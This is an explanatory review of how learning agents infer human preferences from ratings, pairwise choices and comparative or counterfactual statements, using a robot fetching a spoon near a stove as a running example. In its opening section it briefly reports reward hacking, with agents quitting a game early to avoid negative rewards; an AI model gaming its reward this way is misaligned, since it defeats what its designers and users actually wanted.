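# Comparative and counterfactual statements as feedback for learning agents

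## How agents learn what people want from feedback

A learning agent is a program or robot that chooses actions and changes how it chooses based on experience. People mostly train such agents by scoring their attempts or picking the better of two. They also give feedback in words, such as telling a robot to keep farther from the stove, that it should have gone around the table, or that they like this attempt better because it spills less. These statements compare what the agent did with an alternative, and a system can use the contrast to infer what the speaker wants. Methods for this reuse most of the techniques that researchers first developed for learning from scores and choices.

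### States, actions and rewards

The terms used here come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains them with a robot that reaches for an object on a desk. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, which here means the positions and velocities of the robot and the object. An action is one control input to the robot. The current state and action determine how likely each possible next state is. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task. A reward function scores behaviour by how much a person wants it, so the robot might gain reward for getting close to the object and lose reward for hitting an obstacle. The agent tries to choose actions that maximize its total reward.

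A learning agent needs a reward function, and writing one is difficult. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in a busy city. If the designer rewards only final success, the agent may get too little signal to learn from. If the designer adds rewards for intermediate steps, the agent may collect those and never finish the task. Researchers call this reward hacking, and the survey's examples include agents that quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. Computing the reward can also require special equipment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, point to projects that needed thermal cameras or motion trackers for this purpose.

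Some of what people want is a matter of taste. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that clears plates from a kitchen table. Users differ on how far it should stay from obstacles and whether it should hurry, so no designer could settle these questions in advance.

Designers therefore often infer the reward function from people. One way is to watch a person do the task and work out which rewards would explain the behaviour. But Bıyık notes that a robot arm with many joints is difficult to steer, and Kaufmann and colleagues add that people often do not demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. It is easier for the teacher to judge an attempt than to perform one.

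### A spoon near a hot stove

In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024) placed a robot arm in front of a kitchen set where a spoon hung on the wall above a pan on the stove. The arm had to fetch the spoon while avoiding the pan, at the speed the user preferred. A simplified version of this task can show how the inference works.

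A feature is a measurable aspect of behaviour. Take two of them, each on a scale from 0 to 1: distance to the stove, and speed. Trajectory A cuts close to the stove and moves fast, so its features are (0.2, 0.8). Trajectory B swings wider and takes more time, (0.6, 0.5). Suppose the person's reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weight 2 on distance and weight 1 on speed:

$$R(A) = 2 \times 0.2 + 1 \times 0.8 = 1.2 \qquad R(B) = 2 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.5 = 1.7$$

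This person prefers B. The robot can measure the features but cannot observe the weights, and the person could not state them either. Learning the reward function here means estimating the two weights.

The weighted sum is convenient, but it can't represent some preferences. A positive weight on distance from the stove makes more distance always better, though a real person probably wants the arm clear of the stove but not pressed against the far wall. Bıyık found this problem with a robot that played a variant of mini-golf. A linear reward function always favoured shots near the corners of the robot's range, while a more flexible function, fitted to the same number of choices (15), predicted people's preferences significantly better. Many current systems replace the weighted sum with a neural network, but the logic of the inference is the same.

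### Learning from ratings

A rating is a score or a good/bad verdict on one piece of behaviour, and it doesn't specify an alternative. In the basic scheme, a person watches the agent and scores its actions as they happen. The program stores each score with the corresponding state and action, then fits a model that predicts the person's score for any action in any state. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted score.

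Suppose the arm is over the counter and can either cut across the stove or swing wide. The person has scored cutting across twice, at −1 both times, and swinging wide twice, at +1 and 0. A model that predicts the average score gives −1 for cutting across and 0.5 for swinging wide, so the arm swings wide. A fitted model is useful because it also predicts scores for nearby states that nobody has scored.

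Kaufmann and colleagues contrast two well-known systems that interpret scores differently. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009, treats a score as a sample of the action's long-run value, assuming that the agent acts well afterwards. COACH, from 2017, treats it as a measure of how much better the action is than what the agent currently tends to do. If a person stops praising the arm once it reliably swings wide, TAMER's interpretation is that swinging wide has become less valuable, while COACH's is that it is no longer an improvement, which is surely closer to what the person meant.

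People also find it hard to rate behaviour with numbers. *Provable Benefits of Policy Learning from Human Preferences in Contextual Bandit Problems* (2023) says that choices are appealing partly because several researchers found them easier for people to make than ratings, and more accurate.

### Learning from pairwise choices

In a pairwise choice the person sees both behaviours and picks the better one. People are not perfectly consistent, so the learner needs a rule that connects rewards to the probability of each answer. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring B to A a logistic function of the difference of their rewards:

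$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{R(B)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(B) - R(A))}}$$

The rewards of the two spoon trajectories differ by 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5, so a person with these weights would pick B with a probability of about 0.62. Equal rewards would give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2 would give 0.88. Adding ten points to both rewards would not change the probability, because it depends only on their difference.

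The robot uses this rule to infer the person's weights from their choices. Suppose it considers only two candidates, the true weights (2, 1) and the reverse (1, 2), and holds them equally likely. Under (1, 2), A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.6, so the probability of choosing B is 0.45, compared with 0.62 under (2, 1). When the person picks B, the robot scales its belief in each candidate by the probability of B under that candidate, so its belief in (2, 1) rises from 50% to 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.45), or 58%. Bıyık and colleagues update beliefs in this way over a continuous range of weights.

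When the reward function is a neural network, training usually adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If the model gives B a probability of 0.62, the loss is 0.48 when the person picks B and 0.97 when the person picks A. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes the training loop around this step. The agent practises under the current reward function, a teacher compares some of its new attempts, and the program refits the reward function to the larger set of choices.

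The Bradley–Terry model makes assumptions about how people choose, and researchers have challenged them in more than one way. The model normally scores a trajectory by adding up the rewards of all its moments with equal weight. Kim and colleagues doubted that people judge like this, since a single striking event can affect how someone sees a whole attempt. They trained a network that also learns how much weight to give each moment. On four maze tasks with a simulated four-legged robot, agents that learned from real human choices averaged a score of 49 with the new model and 20 with the standard one. Agents that had the benchmark's own reward function scored 59. Kim and colleagues made the human choices themselves, so the test used careful and well-informed teachers.

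Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, raises a different problem, which is that a person may split 50–50 between two options either because they are about equally good or because the difference is large but hard to notice. Xing models this by multiplying the reward difference by an attention factor that varies between comparisons. If the gap to the stove barely shows on the video and the factor is 0.2, the difference of 0.5 acts like 0.1, and the probability of picking B falls to 0.52. A Bradley–Terry learner would conclude that the person hardly cares, and more choices of the same kind would not correct the error. Uneven attention can also be detectable in the data. Under Bradley–Terry, the reward gaps that a learner infers from choices must add up. For example, if X is 1 point better than Y, and Y is 1 point better than Z, then X must be 2 points better than Z. In votes from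 Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two language models, Xing found that the gaps fail to add up by more than sampling noise explains. No single reward function can reproduce such gaps exactly, and the mismatch can arise even when most voters pick the better option in every pair. Uneven attention would account for the mismatch, but the votes alone cannot prove that it is the cause.

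### Simulated teachers

Most experiments in this field replace the person, at least at first, with a simulated teacher, a program that produces feedback from a known reward function. Lee and colleagues explain that collecting answers from people is too slow when a researcher wants to compare many algorithms, and that nobody has access to a real person's reward function to check the learned one against. With a simulated teacher, the experimenter knows the true reward function and can use it to measure the trained agent's performance directly.

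The simplest such program always picks the trajectory with the higher reward. It would choose B over A every time, whereas the Bradley–Terry person chooses it 62% of the time. Lee and colleagues thought this made the test too easy for the algorithms, so they built teachers with particular faults. One follows Bradley–Terry and answers noisily. Another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, and a third puts most weight on the end of each trajectory. Others decline to answer when both trajectories are poor, or declare a tie when the two are close. The two leading algorithms they tested handled ties and skipped questions well, but wrong answers often made them perform much worse.

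A program can also simulate a person who gives verbal feedback. Yang and colleagues' teacher program compares the trajectory it has just seen with the best one available, multiplies the difference in each feature by that feature's weight, and converts the results into the probability of mentioning each feature. Suppose the arm performs A when the best available trajectory is B. The weighted differences are 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 for distance and 1 × (−0.3) = −0.3 for speed. The teacher then comments on the stove with probability 0.75 and on speed with probability 0.25.

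A simulated teacher is only as good as its assumptions about human behaviour. Kim and colleagues gave the same pairs of trajectories to people and to a simulated teacher and found high rates of disagreement on every task. In one maze example, the human considered the direction the robot was heading, which the simulated teacher's reward function ignored. On some easy tasks, the older methods also did better with simulated choices than with human ones, so testing with simulated teachers alone would have overstated how well they work with people. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also reports a gap in performance between the two settings and warns against treating human and simulated preferences as interchangeable. A good result with a simulated teacher is evidence that a method can recover a reward function from feedback of the assumed form, but finding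 out whether people give feedback of that form requires tests with people.

### From choices to sentences

Even a perfectly reliable pairwise choice conveys at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible answers. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. Yang and colleagues point out that the person must watch two whole trajectories to provide it. A choice often conveys far less than one bit. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that asks whether its user prefers a speed of 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The user cannot tell the two apart, so the robot learns almost nothing from the answer.

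A choice also does not show why the person made it. If B is both farther from the stove and slower than A, someone who picks B may be worried about the heat or may dislike fast robots.

One response is to ask better questions. Bıyık and colleagues had the robot choose pairs where it could not predict the person's answer but the person could answer confidently, and users in their study found these questions easier. Another is to let people give fuller answers. Bıyık's thesis covers rankings of several trajectories, and sliders that show how strongly a person prefers one option. Yang and colleagues used language for the same reason. "The robot should move faster" specifies a feature and a direction, and the speaker needs to have watched only one trajectory. A person in the kitchen can give this kind of feedback in at least three ways. After watching A, they can give a direction ("farther from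 the stove") or name an alternative ("you should have gone round the table"). After watching both A and B, they can choose one and give a reason ("this one, because it avoids the pan").

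## What comparative and counterfactual statements say

The three remarks from the kitchen all compare the robot's behaviour with something else, but each leaves a different part of the comparison unstated. When the speaker gives a direction, the listener still has to choose a route, and when the speaker names a route, the listener has to work out what was wrong with the old one. A system that confuses these forms can learn the opposite of what the speaker meant.

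### The forms of feedback

In a comparative statement, the speaker says in which respect and direction the behaviour should differ, as in "slower" or "farther from the stove". Yang and colleagues limit each comparative sentence to one aspect and assume that a speaker asks for a change only if it would raise the reward. In a counterfactual statement, the speaker names an alternative to what happened and says that it would have been better or worse. What happened is called the fact, and the alternative is called the foil. The foil is better than the fact in an upward counterfactual ("you should have gone round the table") and worse in a downward one ("if you had gone left, you would have hit the cup"). A reason is a stated ground for a preference, such as "because it avoids the pan".

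Instructions and corrections can name the same actions as counterfactual statements, but they come earlier. "Go round the table", said before the robot moves, is an instruction. Karalus and Lindner (2021), in *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations*, point out that such advice lacks the contrast of a counterfactual statement. The speaker has not yet seen the robot do anything wrong and may not object to other routes. "You should have gone round the table", said afterwards, also implies that the route the robot took was worse. A correction, such as "a bit to the left", comes while the robot is still moving. The speaker compares the current motion with a slightly different one before seeing how the attempt ends.

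The table gives the typical case for each form, but a speaker can add detail. For example, "ten centimetres farther" is a comparative statement that also gives a size.

| Form | Example | What the speaker compares the behaviour with | Names an alternative? | Names an aspect? | Gives the size of the change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "Good job", −1 | A standard the speaker keeps to themselves | No | No | No |
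| Pairwise choice | "B" | The other behaviour on show | Yes, and the person sees all of it | No | No |
| Comparative statement | "Farther from the stove" | Usually the attempt just seen | No | Yes, with a direction | Usually not |
| Counterfactual statement | "You should have gone round the table" | The foil | Yes, in outline | Usually not | Only as far as the foil fixes it |
| Instruction given beforehand | "Go round the table" | Nothing yet | It names the wanted behaviour, with no contrast | Sometimes | Sometimes |
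| Correction given during the action | "A bit to the left" | What the robot is doing now | Often, for the next movement | Sometimes | Roughly |
| Reason | "Because it avoids the pan" | The other option in the choice it explains | No, the choice supplies it | Yes | No |

People mix these forms. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), 104 pairs of people played a game in which one player steered a robot to collect coloured shapes. The other player could see what each shape was worth and sent chat messages after every round. A trained classifier found praise or criticism in 63% of rounds and descriptions such as "I think yellow is bad" in 34%. Only 6% contained what Sumers and colleagues call imperative feedback, such as "top left would have been better". They suggest that the best route was harder to describe than the best shapes.

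Sumers and colleagues treat "You should have gone to the living room" as a command given in retrospect and group it with instructions. This is enough to identify the action the speaker means, but their basic method then credits the features of going to the living room and does not use the contrast with where the robot actually went.

### Comparatives

A comparative relates two things on a scale. In the usual account from linguistics, "B is faster than A" is true when B is higher than A on the scale of speed. The listener therefore needs to know the scale and what B is compared with, which linguists call the standard of comparison. B can be faster than A without being fast. A trajectory with speed 0.3 is faster than one with speed 0.2, but the speaker may find both slow. Likewise, someone who asks for "slower" may like quick robots and think this one was slightly too fast.

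Speakers usually leave out the standard of comparison. After a single attempt, "faster" most naturally means faster than that attempt. A user who has watched several attempts may mean faster than the last one, or faster than the robot usually goes. If the last attempt ran at 0.8 and the earlier ones at 0.4, a speed of 0.6 would be faster than usual but slower than the last attempt.

The scale can be unclear too. Suppose the arm can reach the spoon by a direct path of 1.0 metre in 2.0 seconds, or by a detour of 1.8 metres in 3.0 seconds. The detour is faster in metres per second (0.6 against 0.5), but the direct path reaches the spoon sooner. "Farther from the stove" could refer to the trajectory's closest point or to its average distance. Choosing a measure is part of grounding, the process of linking the words of a sentence to features, actions or states that the agent can represent.

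"Too slow" adds a purpose. Someone who says that the arm is too slow to save the sauce from burning compares its speed with the lowest speed that would save the sauce. If *v* is the speed of the attempt and *v*<sub>min</sub> is that lowest speed, "faster" asks for a speed above *v*, while "too slow" implies

$$v < v_{\min}$$

If *v* = 0.3 and *v*<sub>min</sub> = 0.5, a new attempt at 0.4 is faster but still too slow. The robot can also use the purpose to decide when to stop speeding up, because at 0.5 the sauce is safe and the complaint gives no reason to go faster. But people often just say "too slow", so the listener learns that there is a threshold but not what it is.

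### Counterfactual conditionals

A person might tell a robot, "If you had gone round the table, you would have missed the cup." The robot did not go round the table, so no recording of the attempt can show directly whether this is true. The best-known accounts of such sentences come from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker, in 1968, and David Lewis, in 1973. Both evaluate the sentence using imagined situations, which they call possible worlds. The listener considers situations in which the if-clause holds and which otherwise differ as little as possible from what happened, then checks whether the rest of the sentence holds there too. In the nearest situations where the robot goes round the table, the cup stands in the same place and the arm moves at its usual speed. A situation in which a child also throws the cup at the robot is too remote to count.

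Adding detail to the if-clause can therefore reverse the conclusion. It may also be true that if the robot had gone round the table at full speed, it would have hit the cup. The nearest situations for this sentence are different because the robot moves faster in them than it actually did. Someone who recommends going round the table means going round it as the robot ordinarily would have, so a learner should not credit every trajectory that takes that route.

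Stalnaker and Lewis disagree about cases where several situations tie for nearest. Suppose the robot could have passed the table on the left or the right, neither path is closer to what it did, and the cup would have been in the way only on the right. On Lewis's account the original sentence is false, because it fails in one of the nearest situations. Stalnaker's account assumes a single nearest situation, but nothing here singles one out, so the sentence is neither true nor false. A robot that took the speaker literally would conclude that both sides were safe, when the speaker may have pictured only the left.

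Nearness is vague, so context has to settle it. The philosopher Lipton notes in *Making a Difference* that this vagueness is worse for conditionals that run backward in time, from a later event to an earlier one. A match clearly would not have lit if nobody had struck it, but it is unclear whether someone would still have struck it if it had not lit. Teachers use both kinds of conditional. When a teacher tells a robot "You should have slowed down," the robot can work out the effects of that earlier change. "You shouldn't have spilled" refers to a result, so the robot must find out for itself whether it should have moved more slowly or put less in the cup.

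Sentences with "should have" also leave out the consequence. A cautious interpretation of "you should have gone round the table" is that going round would have been better. Karalus and Lindner interpret it more strongly, to mean that the speaker's feedback would have been positive instead of negative, and their learner records −1 for the fact and +1 for the foil. But if the speaker thinks the robot's route was terrible and the way round merely poor, going round would have been better but would not deserve a +1.

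### Fact and foil

Philosophers developed the distinction between fact and foil to analyse questions of the form "why P rather than Q?". Lipton argues that a good answer must cite something that caused the fact and has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His example is paresis, a late consequence of untreated syphilis. If Smith had syphilis and Jones did not, Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones contracted paresis. If both men had syphilis, Smith's syphilis still caused his paresis, but it does not explain why he contracted it and Jones did not.

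Lewis had proposed a weaker test, which only requires the answer to cite something that caused the fact and would not have caused the foil. Lipton objects that Smith's syphilis passes this test even when Jones has syphilis too, since Smith's infection could never have given Jones paresis.

The right answer depends on the foil. A drought may explain why India has a famine this year rather than last year. A different cause, such as the government's failure to store food, may explain why the famine is in India rather than in another country.

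The same holds for the reasons people give a robot. "This one, because it avoids the pan" explains why the speaker prefers trajectory B to trajectory A, and it is a good explanation only if A does not avoid the pan. The robot learns that only B avoids the pan and that the speaker cares about this, but it learns nothing about what the trajectories have in common. If neither spilled anything, the speaker has no cause to mention spilling, even if a spill would matter to them more than anything else. If a third trajectory also avoids the pan, the speaker needs another reason to prefer B to it.

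Assuming that a speaker doesn't care about unmentioned features sometimes works. One of Sumers and colleagues' learners lowered its estimate for every feature the teacher did not mention, and also counted a bare mention as approval. With live teachers it scored 43% of the maximum on average, compared with 35% for a version without these two assumptions. But those teachers often described which shapes were valuable in general, so a shape they left out was probably worth little. When a speaker instead gives a reason for choosing between two trajectories, they have grounds to leave out anything the trajectories share.

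Two real trajectories usually differ in several ways. Lipton leaves open what a good explanation requires in such cases, especially when some differences favour the fact and others favour the foil. Someone who chooses B "because it avoids the pan" may like B's lower speed, not care about it, or accept it for the sake of keeping away from the pan.

Speakers often leave the foil unstated. In *Why Someone Asked ‘Why’*, Besch and Gerstenberg give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and answered that banks are where the money is. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything. Besch and Gerstenberg also cite Tim Miller's 2019 survey of research on explanation, which described contrast as perhaps the most important lesson of the social sciences for explainable AI.

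Besch and Gerstenberg used 15 short scenarios to study how people fill in a missing foil, the unstated "rather than" part of a question. In one, Sally opens a window and someone asks why. Participants chose whether the questioner meant Sally rather than Frank, opening the window rather than leaving it shut, or the window rather than the air conditioning. Other groups judged what could happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead. Judgments of what could have happened instead matched the choice of foil best, with a correlation of 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next. A robot that hears only "not that way" could likewise consider what else it could have done.

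A language model may not fill in the missing foil as people do. Judgements of what else could have happened accounted for 67% of the variation in people's choice of foil. Besch and Gerstenberg ran the same analysis on language models' answers and found 37% for GPT-5.2 and 3% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model.

### Hard cases

The word "faster" can describe a difference without expressing a wish. Yang and colleagues paired up trajectories and labelled how the second differed from the first, to teach their system what such words mean. If the second moves faster, "move faster" is a correct label even if every user wants a slow robot, so these labels contain no information about preferences. A system that treated them as wishes would infer that the labeller always prefers the second trajectory, and swapping the two would reverse that inference. When a user who has just watched an attempt says "faster"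 as a wish, they probably want some more speed with little else changed. They have not agreed to let the robot pass closer to the stove in exchange, and they may not want it to go twice as fast.

Karalus and Lindner distinguish a counterfactual action, where the robot does something else in the same state, from a counterfactual state, where it does the same thing in a state where that would have been good. "You should have waited until the counter was clear" combines the two. If the robot put a plate down on a crowded counter, the speaker wanted it to wait at that moment, and would have been happy for it to put the plate down later. A learner that ignored the state would conclude that putting plates down is bad. The speaker has not said how long a wait would be worthwhile, or whether the robot should have cleared the counter itself.

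Someone who answers a pairwise choice with "neither" may find the two options equally good or both unacceptable. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the options' rewards, so it can represent them as equally good, with a difference near zero, but cannot represent that both are unacceptable. For that, the learner needs a third option to compare them with, such as the robot doing nothing and leaving the spoon on the wall. A person who would rather have the robot do nothing may still think that one of the two options is far worse than the other.

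A person who tells a robot "If you had gone left, you would have hit the cup" approves of what the robot did, at least compared with going left. A system that assumes people only mention actions they want would learn the reverse. Sumers and colleagues' rule about bare mentions, which counts "top left" as approval when the software detects no sentiment, could lead to this mistake if the software did not register "hit" as negative. The speaker reveals that they prefer the robot's route to one that hits the cup. But going right might have been better than either, and going left might be fine once someone moves the cup. The speaker can also be wrong about cause and effect, since the arm might have cleared the cup. In that case, the robot should keep what it learned about the speaker's wish to protect the cup and discard the claim about the route.

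Sometimes the speaker names an alternative that the robot cannot carry out, such as reaching over the fridge when its arm is too short. In the nearest situation where the robot does this, its arm is longer. The remark is still evidence about the result the speaker wanted, which may have been to keep the arm away from the stove. It is not evidence that the speaker would want the closest movement the robot can manage, since stretching as far as possible towards the fridge might knock a bottle off the top. The speaker may have mistakenly believed that the arm could reach over the fridge, and may agree that the robot took the best route available. The same problem arises with comparatives when someone says "faster" to a robot that is already at top speed.

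"These are not comedies" can be a complaint, a plain description, or even approval from someone who asked for dramas. Li, Jiang and Li (2026), in *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, tested an algorithm on film recommendations with a simulated user who makes remarks of this kind. There, "The recommendations are not from the 80s" always means that the user wants films from the 80s. Li and colleagues stated this convention in the prompt when they used a language model to extract the user's preferences. Outside the test, a listener has to rely on what the person asked for earlier, or on their tone. If "These are not comedies" is a complaint, the speaker wants comedies, though not every comedy will necessarily do, and they may have nothing else against the films on the list.

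Even a clear complaint can either contradict a system's beliefs or add to them. Suppose the system recommends only comedies because it assumes the user wants them. "I did not want a comedy" contradicts that assumption, whereas "I also wanted something from the 1990s" only adds a requirement. One version of Li and colleagues' algorithm found an acceptable list in 57% of runs when hand-written rules recognised contradictions in the simulated user's stock phrases, and in 21% when a language model did this instead. The model was small (Qwen3-4B), and its prompt for this task did not explain what "not from the 80s" means, so a larger model or a fuller prompt might have done better.

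## Which alternatives people mention when they teach

When a robot knocks over a cup, its owner could name many things that would have prevented it. The robot could have gone round the table or moved more slowly, and someone could have put the cup away beforehand. Most people will mention one or two of these. A system that accounts for which alternatives tend to come to mind can better infer the speaker's preferences from a remark.

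### The changes people imagine first

Psychologists say that a person "undoes" an event when they imagine a change that would have prevented it. In 1982 Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to undo the death of a man in a story, who is killed in a car crash on his way home from work. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in another he had left at an unusual time. Readers tended to undo the crash by changing the unusual detail, so that he took his normal route or left at his normal time.

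Kahneman and Dale Miller developed norm theory from results like these in 1986. They proposed that people often compare an event with similar occasions it brings to mind, rather than with a standard fixed beforehand. People more readily imagine the usual version of an unusual detail than the reverse. Later researchers found that people also tend to imagine changing actions that someone could control. In 1991 Vittorio Girotto, Paolo Legrenzi and Antonio Rizzo wrote a story in which several events delay a man on his way home. Readers mostly undid his decision to stop at a bar rather than the obstacles he couldn't control.

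Suppose a robot overfills cups every day and normally carries them round the table. Today it cuts across the room and spills. Norm theory predicts that its owner will say "you should have gone round", even if filling the cup less would also have prevented the spill. A visitor who has never seen the robot has different norms, perhaps based on how people carry cups, and may mention the overfilling first.

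Two reviews from 2019 brought this research to AI. Ruth Byrne reviewed the evidence on which alternatives people imagine, including their preference for changing exceptional and controllable actions. Tim Miller surveyed research on explanation and concluded that people pick a few causes out of many and favour abnormal ones. Both focused mainly on explanations that machines give to people. When a person is teaching a machine instead, they may leave out the first alternative they think of because the learner could not use it.

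### Better and worse alternatives

Karalus and Lindner designed their learner for upward counterfactuals, partly because, they say, most people find it easier to imagine a better world than a worse one. They cite two psychological papers for this claim, but neither supports it.

Rim and Summerville (2014), in *How far to the road not taken?*, did measure ease. They asked people to imagine six everyday troubles, such as having a tooth cavity or being thirsty, as if each had happened to them either yesterday or a year ago. Half the participants listed ways things could have turned out better, and half listed ways things could have turned out worse, with each person writing as many as came naturally. The table gives the average number per event for the 80 people in the analysis.

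| When the event happened | Better alternatives | Worse alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 2.50 | 2.93 |
| A year ago | 2.85 | 2.50 |

Rim and Summerville found no overall difference between the numbers of better and worse alternatives people listed, which both averaged about 2.7 across the two dates. The balance depended on how recent the event was. People tended to list more worse alternatives than better ones for recent events and the reverse for distant events, though neither difference was statistically significant on its own.

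The other paper, *Counterfactual thinking, persistence, and performance* (Markman, 2008), assigned students to imagine how they could have done better or worse on a set of word puzzles, then measured their mood and their performance on a second set. It did not measure which direction they found easier, but one result hints at a difference. Seven of the 87 students failed to follow the instruction, and all seven imagined better alternatives when asked for worse ones.

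Rim and Summerville summarise earlier studies in which people who had experienced something bad thought of better alternatives (upward counterfactuals) more often than worse ones (downward counterfactuals), especially if they could control the event or expected it to happen again. In a 1993 experiment that Markman describes, people who expected to play more hands of blackjack produced more upward counterfactuals than people who thought they had finished. The usual explanation is that upward counterfactuals help people prepare for next time, while downward ones make them feel better about what happened. Karalus and Lindner's learner accepts a counterfactual only after a negative rating, in a task that it will repeat. People probably tend to think of better alternatives in that situation, so the design may suit them even though the stated reason for it is wrong.

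Two other features of teaching may have opposite effects on which alternatives people mention. A teacher usually comments straight after the attempt, and Rim and Summerville found that people tend to imagine worse alternatives to recent events. But a teacher is also judging someone else's behaviour, and in Rim and Summerville's later experiments, participants imagined better alternatives more often for events that happened to other people than for events that happened to themselves. Nobody in these experiments was teaching, so the results don't show which influence is stronger when a person corrects a robot.

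A downward counterfactual can also motivate people as well as comfort them. Markman distinguishes two ways of thinking about a worse outcome. A driver who narrowly avoids a truck can compare what happened with a crash and feel lucky, or can dwell on the crash that almost happened. Students who dwelt on doing worse felt worse than those who made the comparison, but then worked longer and did better on the second set of puzzles. Likewise, someone who tells a robot "a bit farther left and you would have hit the cup" may be relieved that it missed, or may be warning it to leave more room next time.

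### What teachers told human learners

In the shape-collecting game that Sumers and colleagues studied, teachers seldom named an alternative. Imperative feedback, the category that includes "You should have gone to...", appeared in only 6% of rounds, much less often than praise, criticism or descriptions. The 6% is approximate because the classifier that assigned the labels was trained on just 685 messages and made some errors, which affect the rarest category most.

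The rules of the game gave teachers little reason to name a better route. Twenty objects lay in the four corners of the screen, and the learner had eight seconds, enough to reach one corner. The next round used a different set of objects. "Top left would have been better" was therefore useful only if the learner remembered what had been in the top left, while "Pink squares are valuable" applied to every later round. This may be as good an explanation for why teachers rarely named routes as the difficulty of describing them. A household robot passes the same table every day, so its owner has more reason to say which way it should have gone.

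Sumers and colleagues also tested how much each kind of message could teach by giving their best artificial learner messages of only one kind and having it play 100 new levels. It averaged 58% of the maximum score when it learned from descriptions, 50% from praise and criticism, and 32% from imperative feedback. The levels kept changing, which put feedback that named routes at a disadvantage, as in the original game.

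Much of the praise gave the learner little new information, because both players could see the score after every round. Teachers used descriptions mostly at the start, when learners were doing badly, and shifted to praise as scores improved. Descriptions became more common again when learners did poorly on the sixth level. A system trained on such conversations would get detailed feedback mainly about failures, and less information about which parts of a good attempt mattered.

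### Ratings that refer to something else

Some people try to name an alternative even when they can only give ratings. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal had 18 people train a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. The players used a mouse to send rewards between −1 and 1, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback and said that players could not tell Sophie what to do.

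Many players used object rewards to tell Sophie what to do next anyway. For eight of the 18 players, fewer than half of these rewards were for the last object she had used. The clearest evidence came when she was facing the shelf, where the bowl and the baking tray stood empty. There was nothing to praise about an empty bowl on a shelf, so a positive reward for it could only mean "use this next". Fifteen of the 18 players gave such rewards. Sophie's learning algorithm ignored which object a player had clicked and applied every reward to what had just happened. If she had just turned towards the shelf, a player who rewarded the bowl to get her to pick it up would have rewarded her for turning instead.

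On average, about 70% of a player's rewards were also positive, and most players showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. A reward of zero would then fall below what the player usually gives, so it would not be neutral.

A rating can also depend on what the teacher thinks the learner already knows. Sarin and Cushman (2023), in *Exploring Teaching with Evaluative Feedback*, asked 243 people to guide a learner towards one of 64 objects, which differed in six features, such as shape and colour. The target was worth 100 points and every other object 1. Teachers could respond to each choice only with a rating from "very bad" to "very good", which Sarin and Cushman scored from −2 to 2.

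The learner was actually a program with a fixed script. Its second choice had the right shape, and its third had the right shape and colour. Its fourth always had two features right, but which two depended on the group. If the learner kept the correct shape and got one new feature right, teachers gave it −0.27 on average. If it kept the colour and lost the shape, they gave −0.93. If it lost both and found two new correct features, they gave −1.32. All three versions of the fourth choice were worth one point and equally close to the target.

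Sarin and Cushman conclude that teachers used their ratings to communicate, and wanted to consolidate what the learner seemed to have understood before moving on. A program that treats each rating as the value of an object would rank the third choice as the worst of the three. The teachers more likely meant that the learner should have kept the shape and colour it had already got right. They were comparing the choice with earlier attempts, and could have said so if they had been able to speak freely.

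### How hard feedback is to give

Saying more takes effort, but it is hard to measure how much. Koppol, Admoni and Simmons, in *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans* (2021), compared four ways of teaching with 144 participants, half working with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. In the lander task, each person flew the lander themselves, rated videos of landings thumbs-up or thumbs-down, chose the better of two videos, and used a slider to mark the best part of a single video.

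People said that marking the best part took the most mental effort. It was also the slowest and most frustrating method in both tasks. With the lander, pairwise choices took longer than thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and felt harder, and people were less confident in them. Flying the lander felt fairly easy, even though it required the most input. People ranked it first, followed by pairwise choices, so they didn't simply prefer the methods that required the least work.

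Koppol and colleagues measured mental load in a second way, by asking participants to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions should mean that the main task takes more attention. By this measure, marking the best part was not the hardest method, and in the caption task people reacted fastest while doing it. Koppol and colleagues suggest that people may have had more chances to respond to the circle because they spent longer on the main task.

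None of the four methods involved giving feedback in sentences. To say "you should have gone round the table", a person has to find the moment that mattered, as in marking a video, and supply a better action, as in flying the lander. People found the first hard and the second easy, so we can't clearly predict from the study how hard they would find giving counterfactual statements.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, studied feedback in words, though to chatbots and not to robots. They cite a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations in which fewer than 4% contained any feedback, and much of that was as vague as "wrong". To find out why, they interviewed 16 people, of whom 11 regularly used chatbots for complex tasks. They identified four barriers:

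- The chatbot loses track of the goal, so users start again or do the work themselves.
- Users cannot easily check whether the answer is true, or whether the chatbot has followed their feedback, so they skip the checking.
- Users struggle to put the problem into words, and the chatbot does not ask what they mean.
- Users give too little information, often because it takes less effort to repeat the request.

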